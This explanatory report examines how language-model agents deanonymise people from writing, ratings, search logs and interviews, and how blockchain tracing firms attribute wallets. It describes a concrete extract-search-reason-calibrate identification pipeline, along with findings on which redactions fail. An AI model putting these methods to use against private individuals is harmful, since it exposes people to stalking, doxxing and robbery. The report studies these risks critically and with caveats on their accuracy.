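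Those results are good, but the rewriting model had information on exactly which cues this agent used, and another investigator may use different ones. Patchy editing could also be noticeable, since *Better Call Claude* found that language models are sensitive to style changes even between single sentences.

A writer might also imitate somebody else. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write in the style of particular people, then tested whether established verification systems would attribute the results to those people. The systems rejected the imitations, some more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because the model used a wider and less predictable vocabulary than human writers do.

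Newer models may be better mimics. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked it who had written them. Of the 166 users it had good knowledge of and could already identify from real comments, it named 45% as the author of at least one comment imitating them. The same model wrote the comments and attributed them, so this doesn't show that a forensic system or a human reader would be fooled. If they were, a forger could use stylometry to frame someone.

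### Buterin's challenge

In June 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin invited people to find a document about Ethereum that he had published this decade without his name on it. He issued the challenge after seeing claims that AI text analysis would make online anonymity untenable. His only other hint was that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important. He said he had no idea how hard the search would be.

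In July he declared a winner, who had used AI in the search.

Buterin then explained how he had hidden his style. He wrote the post in Chinese in 2024, translated it into English with Qwen 2.5, and corrected the translation's mistakes by hand. Qwen 2.5 is an open-weight model that he ran on his own computer, so no company received a copy of the draft. Most people would not go to this much trouble, but the winning AI still recognized his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms. He pointed out that his method disguised only the prose, so these habits remained in the translation.

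Function words would be useless for identifying a writer who disguises their style with a translation program, because the program chooses most of them. The order in which someone introduces ideas and the kind of examples they use are much harder to change. The writer would have to explain things in a way that doesn't come naturally, and would probably explain them less well.

The case is weak evidence of how often such searches succeed. Buterin is close to an ideal target because he has published an enormous amount. crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin challenges AI to unmask his anonymous Ethereum work* lists blog posts, research notes, technical comments and social media posts that an AI could compare with an unsigned text. The searchers also knew that Buterin had written an anonymous document and had to find it, whereas someone trying to unmask an ordinary pseudonym has the document and must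 find its author, who could be almost anyone. An open challenge can also attract many guesses, and we can't tell from one correct guess how many others were wrong.

The searcher also knew the winning answer was correct only because Buterin confirmed it. A whistleblower would have stayed silent, leaving the searcher with a plausible name and no way to check it. Even so, an employer or a criminal might well act against the whistleblower on suspicion alone.

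### The search for Bitcoin's creator

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous author of the 2008 Bitcoin paper, wrote hundreds of forum posts and emails before stopping in 2011. People have compared that writing with suspects' writing ever since. No attempt has produced an identification that the evidence supports, and every person named in the cases below denies being Nakamoto.

In 2014 a group of students at Aston University in England, led by the linguist Jack Grieve, compared Satoshi Nakamoto's Bitcoin paper with texts by 11 people already suspected of writing it. The writing of one American computer scientist was clearly the closest match. But one of the 11 had to come first even if none of them wrote the paper. The suspects also belonged to a small circle that had discussed digital money for years, so the words and phrases they shared with Nakamoto may be common to the whole circle.

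Journalists trying to identify Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, have combined text analysis with other clues or not used it at all. In 2014, *Newsweek* named a retired engineer in California whose birth name was Satoshi Nakamoto. Reporters surrounded his house and chased his car, and he later said that the article had damaged his chances of finding work. In 2024, an HBO documentary pointed to a Canadian developer, largely based on its director's interpretation of a 2010 forum reply. The developer went into hiding, fearing robbery or kidnapping. In April 2026, *The New York Times* argued that a British cryptographer was Nakamoto, partly based on similarities in their writing.

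Researchers believe that Nakamoto mined about a million bitcoins and has hardly touched them, so an article that wrongly identifies someone of ordinary means as Nakamoto can endanger them by making them look like a billionaire.

Newer language models can't easily settle who Nakamoto is. Desai and colleagues used unpublished or very recent texts to make sure that a model wasn't just recalling who wrote them, but Nakamoto's writing has been online for well over a decade, along with articles and forum threads arguing for one suspect or another. If a model names one of these suspects, its answer may be based on writing style or on the most popular theory in its training data, and its explanation would probably sound convincing either way.

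A message signed with the private keys to Nakamoto's earliest coins would be far better evidence than any comparison of style, though it would prove only that the signer has the keys now. People named in the press as Nakamoto can't clear themselves in a similar way, because nobody can prove that they don't have a key.

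## Experiments in which AI agents name the person behind a record

In 2026, four studies measured how often AI agents with web access correctly identify the person behind an anonymised or pseudonymous text. All four tested agents on the same set of published interviews.

### Four attempts on one set of interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed names and some other details. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent research project.

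In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for each publication, gave every candidate a confidence rating, and noted what did and didn't fit. Seven matches were rated "very high", and Li accepted six after checking by hand. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Typing the requests into ordinary chatbots with web search worked about as well.

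Finding a paper doesn't always reveal which of its authors gave the interview, but some of these publications were theses, which have only one author. Li rejected the seventh match because the project still seemed to be under review, but the search had found earlier papers by much the same group. The scientist may therefore become identifiable once the new paper comes out.

Li notified Anthropic a day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have understood it differently, since the script for the general workforce interviews promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

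Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) matched six interviews in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, but they can't tell whether these are the same six as Li's because neither study disclosed any names.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, used an agent to try to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass, it reported a confident match for 124, but for 60 of those it had only found Anthropic's data set on the web. The researchers repeated the promising searches up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. That left 43 people, or 3.4% of the total.

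None of the four studies had a list of the real participants. Repeating a search can show that the agent is consistent, but not that it is right. The 3.4% is also much lower than the shares in the smaller studies, which used interviews chosen because they described identifiable research.

### Hacker News users with their names removed

Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they could check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that directly identified the person, such as a personal website, a username or the name of a project they had founded. It kept employers, universities, interests and even the names of colleagues. The agent then used this summary to search the web for the person.

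The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Two smaller tests used Reddit users who had also revealed their identities.

| Targets | Number | Correct | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |

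Each Hacker News search cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues write that the same work could take a human investigator hours. That is plausible, but they didn't give the task to any investigators, so the size of the saving is unknown.

The targets had probably made little effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The agent found only a quarter of the users in their career-advice group, many of whom had discussed software jobs in general terms. This suggests that the agent's success depends a lot on how much identifying detail people post.

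Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that people can no longer rely on nobody spending hours or days investigating them. His claim applies only to people who have left enough clues for a patient investigator to identify them.

### Extract, search, reason and calibrate

The web agent depends on a search engine whose workings outsiders can't inspect, and the test gave only one combination of precision and recall. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches profiles between two fixed collections. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A stalker who knows a victim's name and wants to find their pseudonym would face the same task.

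The system works in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads a user's posts and writes a short biography covering work, places, interests and similar details.
2. Search: another model converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If a LinkedIn page shows ten years at a shipping company in Rotterdam, a Hacker News user who complains about container software and Dutch trains should have a similar list. The system keeps the 100 closest accounts.
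3. Reason: a cheap model compares those 100 with the LinkedIn profile and picks the likeliest, or none. A more capable model then examines that one pair closely.
4. Calibrate: the capable model states how confident it is, and the system gives a name only above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall.

For comparison, the researchers adapted a method that Narayanan and Shmatikov published in 2008 for matching anonymised Netflix ratings with public film reviews. The adapted version records which of 332 attributes each person has, such as a programming language or an employer, and gives more weight to rare ones. The table shows the recall of each method.

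| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The gap between 0.1% and 45.1% is partly due to a weak baseline. The classical method was designed for ratings, and a checklist of 332 attributes leaves out most of what people write. The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is a better measure of what the reasoning contributes, because both versions searched the same biographies.

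Even the 45.1% recall at 99% precision is uncertain because it depends on very few errors. The system made about 445 correct matches and about four wrong ones, so a couple more mistakes would force a stricter threshold and could lower recall considerably. In a separate analysis that varies the number of candidates, the paper reports 33.0% recall at the same precision with all 89,000 candidates. At 90% precision, the two analyses give nearly the same recall.

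A larger pool of candidates protects people less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Extrapolating that trend gives 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has tested the system on pools close to those sizes.

How much the target has revealed matters more. In another test, the researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one forum and tried to match each user's posts in the largest forum to their posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Each additional transaction date or token on Ethereum narrows the search in much the same way.

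### When most targets have no match

Every target in these tests had a match to find. A real searcher may have a list of pseudonyms whose owners mostly can't be found, and the formula given earlier shows how much this lowers precision.

Suppose a system correctly identifies 45% of the people who have a match. It also gives a wrong name to 0.5% of them, and to 0.5% of the people who have no match. These rates are invented, but they are close to the results above. If everyone has a match (*π* = 1), then

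$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.005} \approx 98.9\%$$

If only one person in a hundred has a match (*π* = 0.01), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.45}{0.01 \times 0.45 + 0.01 \times 0.005 + 0.99 \times 0.005} \approx 47\%$$

Of 10,000 targets, 100 have a match, and the system finds 45 of them. It also names the wrong person about 50 times, nearly always for pseudonyms that had no match, so more than half of the names it gives are wrong.

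The cost per correct name also rises when few targets are findable. If only one target in a hundred were findable, an agent that costs $1 to $4 per search and finds 67% of findable people would cost roughly $150 to $600 for each correct name. That is no longer a trivial sum, but it is still cheap for a criminal looking for wealthy victims.

Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that their system kept about 9% recall at 90% precision even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. This was in a different experiment, in which they tried to match the earlier and later halves of Reddit users' histories, with a year's gap between the halves.

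Both results can be true because the system can use a stricter threshold when matches are rare. If 1,000 of 10 million targets have a match, a system with 9% recall correctly identifies 90 of them. To reach 90% precision, it can give only 10 wrong names, or about one for every million people without a match. At the 0.5% error rate in the example above, it would give about 50,000. The stricter threshold prevents nearly all of these errors but also loses four-fifths of the correct matches.

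The researchers had only about 5,000 profiles with no match. A single wrong name among them would be an error rate of 200 in a million, which is far too high for this result, so the system must have made no such mistakes at the threshold used. But a system with a true error rate of 0.06% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 5,000 profiles without a mistake. At that error rate, precision would be about 1.5%, not 90%, if one target in 10,000 had a match. By the same reasoning, the test firmly supports 90% precision only if at least about 6% of the targets have a match. Lermen and colleagues themselves present success in the rarest cases as a conjecture.

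The split histories also differ from two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart, because each user posted both halves on the same site under the same username and had no reason to change how they wrote or what they revealed.

### Sparse ratings and old search logs

A film rating records a film, a score and a date, much as a payment records a token, an amount and a date. Ko and colleagues returned to the Netflix data to test whether general-purpose agents could match such records without a specially designed algorithm.

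The researchers took the rating histories of 1,000 Netflix users and gave the agent a few ratings by one of them. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they changed about half the scores by one star and moved the dates by up to 21 days. The agent could write and run code but couldn't use the web, and they gave it only plain-language instructions to compare films, scores, dates and overall patterns. They repeated the test on three random samples of users. The classical method needs a limit on how far apart two dates can be and still count as a match, and they tried two limits.

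| Ratings known | Classical, 14 days | Classical, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With two ratings, GPT-5 linked 79.2% of users, which Ko and colleagues compare with 56.0% for the classical method. That 56.0% depends on a 14-day limit, which rules out some true matches because dates had moved by up to 21 days, so 60.2% is the fairer comparison. GPT-5 made better use of weak evidence, such as which of two plausible users had the closer dates, while Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved. With four or more ratings, every method did well and the differences between them were small.

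The agent matched or beat a published attack without anyone tuning it, which is some of the better evidence that AI reduces the expertise needed. However, the agent's instructions came from privacy researchers who knew what to compare.

The Netflix result is suggestive for payments but doesn't transfer directly. The pool was tiny compared with Ethereum's, and each Netflix user had one record in it, while a cryptocurrency owner may have many addresses or none. The agent also found a customer code, not a name, so this was linkage rather than identification. An ordinary database query can handle exact amounts and dates, so the Netflix test is more relevant to cases where someone remembers only that a colleague bought "a couple of ETH" around Easter and sold some other token that summer.

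#### From searches to names

Ko and colleagues also used a Gemini agent to name people from their search histories. In 2006, the internet company AOL released its customers' search histories with code numbers in place of their names. The researchers removed histories in which people seemed to have searched for themselves, then chose 40 with repeated searches for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent read each history, guessed what kind of person had made the searches, and looked for matching people on the web.

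The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. Some had searched for things connected to their own business, which also appeared in public registries. Others had made searches that together suggested a profession, a local institution and a particular way of life, or had looked up an unusual creative project or competition that appeared elsewhere under their name.

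The researchers had picked promising histories, so the agent's 10 identifications out of 40 can't be read as a success rate for AOL customers in general. They also didn't know the customers' true identities, so some of the 10 could be other people who happen to fit. In a smaller test on 30 anonymised ChatGPT conversations, the agent named one person. The researchers could confirm that name because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people they knew.

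As with a blockchain address, a name attaches to everything else in the history, including searches about illness, debt or divorce.

### AgentDoxx and its 822 invented interviews

Wen and Li had no known identities to check their 43 matches against, so they built a test in which the identities were known. They started with people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and had linked to a personal or professional website. A language model collected facts from those websites. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, then used the facts to write an interview with each person about using AI at work, hinting at identifying details instead of stating them. People reviewed the interviews that two other models had flagged, and the researchers removed all personal names.

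This produced 822 synthetic interviews, whose subjects were known but had never said any of the words. When Wen and Li mixed 50 of them with 50 real Anthropic interviews, human judges correctly told real from synthetic 49.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings. Those with web access could make up to 10 searches, but the researchers blocked results from the original Reddit forum. The five best combinations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects. These included two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so a developer's monitoring wouldn't stop someone who ran them privately.

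The models often listed several candidates, most of them wrong. But they also gave each candidate a confidence label, so an attacker could ignore everything below "high". For six of the combinations with web access, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. The reliability of each label varied by model, however. Candidates that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "high" were correct only 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "very high". An attacker would need some cases with known answers to find out which labels to trust.

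#### Recognition and search

Without web access, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training, while GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, identified 2.8%. Newer models named peer reviewers from a single text in a similar way, but here a language model had written the text, so the clues had to come mainly from the facts in it.

Wen and Li could often see whether an agent had recognised someone from memory or found them by searching. If it searched for the right name before that name had appeared in any result, it must have already identified the person. Kimi K3 correctly identified people this way in 22.4% of all the interviews. In another 19.1%, it found the name in its search results first. When the researchers reran both groups without web access, Kimi K3 still correctly named 81% of the people in the first group and 25%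 in the second.

The hardest part was getting the right person's name into the search results. When it appeared there, the agents identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best combination retrieved it for only 53% of the interviews.

Counting only confident answers, the models found 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are all online and together usually fit one person, whereas a film credit is shared with a whole cast. A cryptocurrency owner who runs a public project is probably more like the professor, but one who trades in the evening and never mentions their day job may be harder to find than either the professor or the actor.

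The 48% figure doesn't apply to people in general. Everyone in the test had sought publicity, and over 40% were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. The interviews were also based on facts from websites the agents could search, so they contained better clues than most real interviews would. Wen and Li identified the person behind 3.4% of the real Anthropic interviews. That test used a weaker model and stricter rules for accepting a match, so the choice of people doesn't explain the whole gap, but the lower rate is still a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the 48%.

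#### What editing the text achieved

Removing names is the usual way to protect people in published text. Wen and Li tested it on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, so the starting accuracy was much higher than in the full test. They compared software that masks the names of people, places and organisations with stronger kinds of editing.

| Editing | Average share identified |
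|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Identifying phrases removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking names did little to prevent identification because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and the years it took. After masking, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one model, and Kimi K3 alone identified that share.

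The agents' search records show which details identified people, so the researchers trained a small model on those records to find the phrases worth removing. Replacing details with false ones worked about as well on average as removing them, but some agents noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still chose the right person. False details would also make the interviews much less useful for research.

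Nobody can edit a blockchain payment, so these defences could protect only the text connected to it. They would suit a company about to publish customer interviews or support conversations. Wen and Li also tested instructions telling the agents to protect privacy, but this measure relies on whoever runs the model to include them.

### Does any test start from a wallet?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that gives an AI agent a wallet, has it name the owner, and checks the name against a known answer. The studies above start with a person's writing, film ratings or searches. Agents have also been tested on ledger data, but those tests stop at addresses and don't involve naming the owners.

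*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a few known transfers from each of 24 real cases, mostly thefts, and had it find the other transfers involved in laundering the money. Using GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than any in the identification studies, the agent averaged 80.8% precision and 59.7% recall. In the three largest cases, it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers because it stopped long before it had seen most of them.

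*ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) explicitly excludes real-world attribution from its task. Its agent recognised 89% of the undisclosed custodial services (companies, such as exchanges, that hold customers' funds) that the money reached, but getting a customer's name from such a company would still usually take a subpoena. *CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 incidents and likewise scores transfers and paths rather than the identification of people.

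Other work comes close to such an experiment. Smirnov and colleagues used a language model to extract clues from posts, but matched the clues to accounts only in simulations. *From Tokens to Ties* (2026) describes a tool that connects wallets to social media accounts, partly through ENS names and labels that owners have published themselves. This is useful for studying communities, but it doesn't test whether the tool can find someone who hasn't published such a name or label. Allen and colleagues surveyed how machine learning deanonymizes transactions and listed three usual routes: centralised services, patterns on the ledger, and network traffic. They did not list agents that read the owner's posts.

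The cryptocurrency press has been less cautious. In *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media*, Protos reported that influencers were treating Lermen and colleagues' results as a warning about wallets. Protos noted that the researchers hadn't focused on wallets, but called the implications for cryptocurrency obvious.

Applying these results to wallets is an inference, and its reliability depends on what the owner has made public. If someone has posted an address under a forum username, the agent can ignore the ledger and investigate the username, which is the task Lermen and colleagues tested. The agent can do the same with an ENS name that the owner also uses on social media. About a tenth of the personal wallets traced from the Celsius filing had an ENS name.

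Most wallets show only a list of payments. An agent would first have to connect those payments to something a person wrote, and the evidence for that step is much weaker. It comes mainly from the Netflix test, which used a pool of 1,000, and from simulated searches on Ethereum. Errors at this step would carry over to the next. If the agent picks the right profile half the time, and 90% of the names it then gives are correct for the profile, only about 45% of its names will belong to the wallet's owner.

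Newer models may do better at both steps. Ko and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and the main tests by Lermen and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. GPT-6 Astra has also succeeded GPT-5.6 Terra, the July 2026 model that Wen and Li tested, and none of the four studies used Claude Fable 5.2. On the 143 interviews in the editing test, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 42% of the subjects before any editing, and GPT-5.6 Terra identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 Mini came out fifteen months earlier, but it was a budget model even when it was new. A better model still can't find an owner who has left no public trace, so it would raise recall only among those who have.

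To test the whole path from wallet to person, researchers could take wallets whose owners have put an ENS name on a public profile, hide that name from the agent, and see whether the agent can still identify the owner. The owners would again be people who hadn't tried to hide. The test would also need many wallets whose owners have no public profile, to show how often the agent names the wrong person.

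## AI in commercial blockchain tracing and its accuracy in court

To identify a wallet's owner, police and exchanges usually buy access to databases in which tracing firms have already labelled many addresses. In 2026, several of these firms introduced AI agents that search the databases for customers. An agent's answer depends heavily on whether the labels are right.

### Where attribution tags come from

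A tracing firm can buy something from a service and note which address receives the money, as academic researchers did in 2013. It can also collect addresses from forums and websites, and its customers report what they find in their own cases. When police seize a service's computers, they may find a full list of its addresses. Chainalysis, the best-known firm, also draws on data leaks, court documents and exchanges, according to Money Laundering News, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr.

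A test purchase is more reliable than a forum post because it directly shows the address where the service took payment that day, while the post is only someone's claim. An investigator who sees the finished label may not know which of the two it is based on.

Chainalysis sells data, software and research to government agencies, exchanges, banks and security companies in more than 70 countries, as Torpey (2026) reports in *AI Cops Are Now Tracking Crypto Transactions Through the Dystopian Blockchain Panopticon*. The company says it has identified more than 180,000 entities. In July 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded TRM Labs, a Chainalysis competitor, a $94.7 million contract for tracing software and support. Chainalysis is challenging the award in court because ICE didn't open the contract to competition.

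### Using language models to reconcile tags

Two sources can tag the same address differently. One might label it "btc-e" and categorize it as an "exchange", while another labels it "btc-e.com" and categorizes it as a "service". A program may count these as two companies, even though a person can see they are the same one.

In *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities*, Avice, Haslhofer and colleagues (2025) used language models to match each tag's label to the right entry on a list of known organisations and services, or to none. The tags and the list came from GraphSense, an open-source tracing platform with over 500,000 public tags and 2,862 list entries. Removing duplicates left 2,570 different labels. Comparing every label with every entry would take about 7.4 million comparisons, which would require a lot of computation if a language model made them all.

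Ordinary software therefore shortens the list first. It removes entries of an unrelated type, so a tag marked "exchange" can match an exchange or a general service but not a gambling site. It then breaks each name into overlapping groups of three characters. For example, "btc-e" becomes "btc", "tc-" and "c-e", all of which occur in "btc-e.com". The software scores each entry by the groups it shares with the tag, giving more weight to groups that few names contain. The five best-scoring entries go to the language model, which picks one or answers that none fits.

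The model helps when spelling alone could mislead. For example, the label "curvefinance_UST-StableSwapUST" refers to the trading service Curve Finance but shares the word "StableSwap" with the entries for two of Curve's competitors.

The correct entry was among the five candidates 93% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between candidates with an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 94%. Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that runs on consumer hardware, reached 90%. A police force could presumably accept the slightly lower score to keep its case data on its own computers. The most economical wording of the instructions cut the cost by 90% and lowered performance by 1%.

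The scores measure whether the model understood the label, not whether the label is true. If somebody had wrongly tagged a shop's address "btc-e", the model would match it to the exchange BTC-e and the test would count a success. Reconciling names helps expose some false tags, because once every source uses the same name for the same company, two tags that still disagree about an address are a real conflict that someone can investigate. Reconciling names can't expose a false tag that several sources have copied from each other.

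Most of the evidence also comes from GraphSense's own labels. The two outside collections were small, with 126 tags and 100 reports of cryptocurrency crimes, and only 99 of the 226 records had a correct entry to find. How well the method would work on a commercial firm's private tags is unknown.

### What the 2026 products do

Chainalysis introduced what it calls blockchain intelligence agents in late March 2026. According to Kyivska's *AI goes hunting*, the user asks a question in ordinary language, and the system selects the data, plans the analysis and writes up its findings for a person to verify. TRM Labs launched a similar assistant, Co-Case Agent, the same month. Elliptic launched Decode in September, which answers questions about the risks attached to an address or payment.

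A fourth firm, Crystal Intelligence, previewed its own AI investigator on 18 November. The next day, Chainalysis released a limited preview of Chain, a workspace that gives agents access to all of the company's tracing data. Chain can diagram a money trail, write a report on it, and save an investigator's method as a reusable routine. Chainalysis said its staff had used it to follow the $6.3 billion that hackers stole from the exchange Binance in October. The thieves spread the money over nearly a dozen blockchains and kept moving it through bridges, services that take in funds on one blockchain and pay them out on another. Investigators normally have to look up both ends of each transfer, but Chainalysis's staff asked the agent to find the matching ends.

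#### Following a trail or naming an owner

Suppose stolen coins go from address A through a bridge to address B, and from B to address C, which the database lists as belonging to an exchange. An agent that reports this has followed the payments and looked up the tag for C. Anyone can check the payments against the public ledgers, although matching the two ends of a bridge may involve some inference. If the tag is wrong, the error was already in the database.

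Suppose the agent adds that B, which has no tag, probably belongs to the owner of a fourth address because both are active at the same hours. This is a new attribution that the ledger can't confirm. Its accuracy depends on how well the agent reasons, which somebody would have to test separately.

Nearly everything Torpey reports about Chain resembles the A-to-C example, but AI tools may soon go beyond such work. Before awarding its contract, ICE asked vendors about "agentic data retrieval and entity resolution". Entity resolution means deciding which records refer to the same person or organisation, so it could include new attributions. Chainalysis also lets customers connect Chain to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. In experiments, agents built on such models have named people from their online posts, and a customer could in principle have one agent read both the tags and the posts. The tags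 would help less with private individuals, because tracing firms mostly label exchanges and other services.

The firms advertise speed. An employee of the payments company MoonPay says in a testimonial that Chain turned a 45-minute investigation into a five-minute task. If verifying the result then takes half an hour, the saving is ten minutes, but the testimonial gives no figure for verification time. Chainalysis also cites 450 billion mapped transactions and 10 million investigations, but these figures measure size, and none of the announcements, as Torpey describes them, includes an error rate.

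The closest public figures come from the AMLBench test, in which an agent using GPT-6 Astra traced laundered money with about 81% precision and 60% recall. The agent didn't have a commercial firm's data, so Chain might do considerably better. Chainalysis could test this by running Chain on the same 24 cases.

### The Bitcoin Fog case

*United States v. Sterlingov* is the most thorough court examination of commercial tracing. On 12 March 2024, a federal jury in Washington convicted Roman Sterlingov of money laundering conspiracy and other crimes for operating Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that handled hundreds of millions of dollars. The judge later sentenced him to 150 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*.

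Government experts used Reactor, Chainalysis's main tracing software, to assign more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog and to trace payments between the mixer and Sterlingov. Reactor groups addresses by applying the co-spending rule, looking for behaviour patterns particular to each service, and using off-chain information such as leaks and court records. The case is older than the AI agents, but the agents search data that Chainalysis built with these techniques.

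Earlier disputes over blockchain analysis had mostly concerned search warrants. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* explains that a warrant requires only probable cause, a different standard from the one for expert evidence at trial. A federal judge must decide whether a trial expert's methods are reliable. Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, the judge considers whether anyone has tested them, whether other experts have reviewed them, how often they are wrong, and whether specialists generally accept them. Judge Randolph Moss held hearings on these questions in the summer of 2023.

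#### A tool with no recorded error rate

Elizabeth Bisbee, who led investigations at Chainalysis's government business, testified that she knew of no scientific evidence for the accuracy of the company's Reactor software. Chainalysis relied on customer feedback, according to CoinDesk's column *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023). The column adds that Chainalysis confirmed in July 2023 that it had not collected false positive or false negative rates. The column is openly hostile, but the judge also accepted that no compiled error rate existed.

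Bisbee defended Reactor as cautious, saying it tends to leave out addresses that belong to a service rather than add ones that don't.

The defence's most damaging critic was Jonelle Still, who worked at CipherTrace, a competing tracing firm owned by Mastercard. In a 41-page report, she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete", according to Fortune (2024). She also pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis the Theranos of Blockchain Forensics* describes more specific complaints that Bisbee's report misidentified several change addresses and that treating a whole cluster as one entity hides which address made a payment. According to Still, some Chainalysis customers had complained to CipherTrace about Reactor's errors.

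Mastercard withdrew her testimony in February 2024, so the jury never heard any of this from her. The company told the court that the data she had relied on was itself "unverifiable and unauditable". This suggests that the problem is common to the industry, since a firm that sold the same kind of product would not vouch for its own data in court. The withdrawal doesn't refute her criticisms of Reactor, some of which did not depend on CipherTrace data.

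The defence had trouble checking Reactor. It proposed an expert to examine the source code, and Chainalysis (2023) responded by proposing a court order to keep the code confidential. At the judge's urging, the company gave the defence a more detailed account of how Reactor recognises patterns of behaviour. According to court papers quoted by Reason, that account didn't exist when the government's two experts wrote their reports. The experts had therefore relied on the clusters without that explanation of how the software made some of them.

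#### Why the judge admitted the evidence

Judge Moss ruled on 29 February 2024 that the jury could hear the evidence. He treated the *Daubert* questions as a guide and not as a checklist. Money Laundering News sets out his answers:

| Question | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | Yes. Manual tracing and a competitor's software gave similar, slightly different results. |
| Have other experts reviewed it? | Not Reactor itself, but academics widely accept the co-spending rule. |
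| What is the error rate? | Nobody has compiled one, but Reactor is conservative and no false positives had come to light. |
| Do specialists accept it? | Yes. Government agencies and financial institutions use it widely. |

The answer about error rates is the weakest. Even a cautious method has an error rate, and a company that doesn't record its false positives is unlikely to be able to show a court many of them. Agreement with other tools is weaker support than it seems, because two programs that both use the co-spending rule will make the same mistake when strangers fund a payment together. The academic support for co-spending also doesn't extend to Reactor's private rules about behaviour. The judge reasonably thought that rules tailored to individual services were a poor fit for peer review, but that leaves outsiders unable to inspect the least-studied part of the software.

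Some of the other evidence that Reactor worked was good. Luke Scholl, an FBI specialist who had used Reactor since 2016, testified that investigators check its attributions daily. He said that when Reactor assigns an address to an exchange, they subpoena the exchange, and its records consistently confirm the match. These checks test Reactor against independent records, but they work better for exchanges than for mixers, which usually neither keep such records nor answer subpoenas.

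Federal agents had also sent money through Bitcoin Fog undercover, so they knew which payments were theirs. Reactor correctly labelled the mixer's addresses in those payments, and Scholl reached the same result by hand. This tested Reactor on the mixer at issue, but it could involve only a tiny fraction of the 900,000 addresses.

The most precise figure came from a cooperating defendant, whose identity is confidential, who reviewed a set of clustered addresses. According to that review, 99.9146% were correct, or all but about one in 1,171. At that rate, about 770 of the addresses assigned to Bitcoin Fog would be wrong. That would hardly affect a case about the mixer as a whole, but it could matter a great deal to the owner of one of those addresses. A single review can't establish the error rate for other services. This one also counted only addresses that were wrongly included, not those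 Reactor missed.

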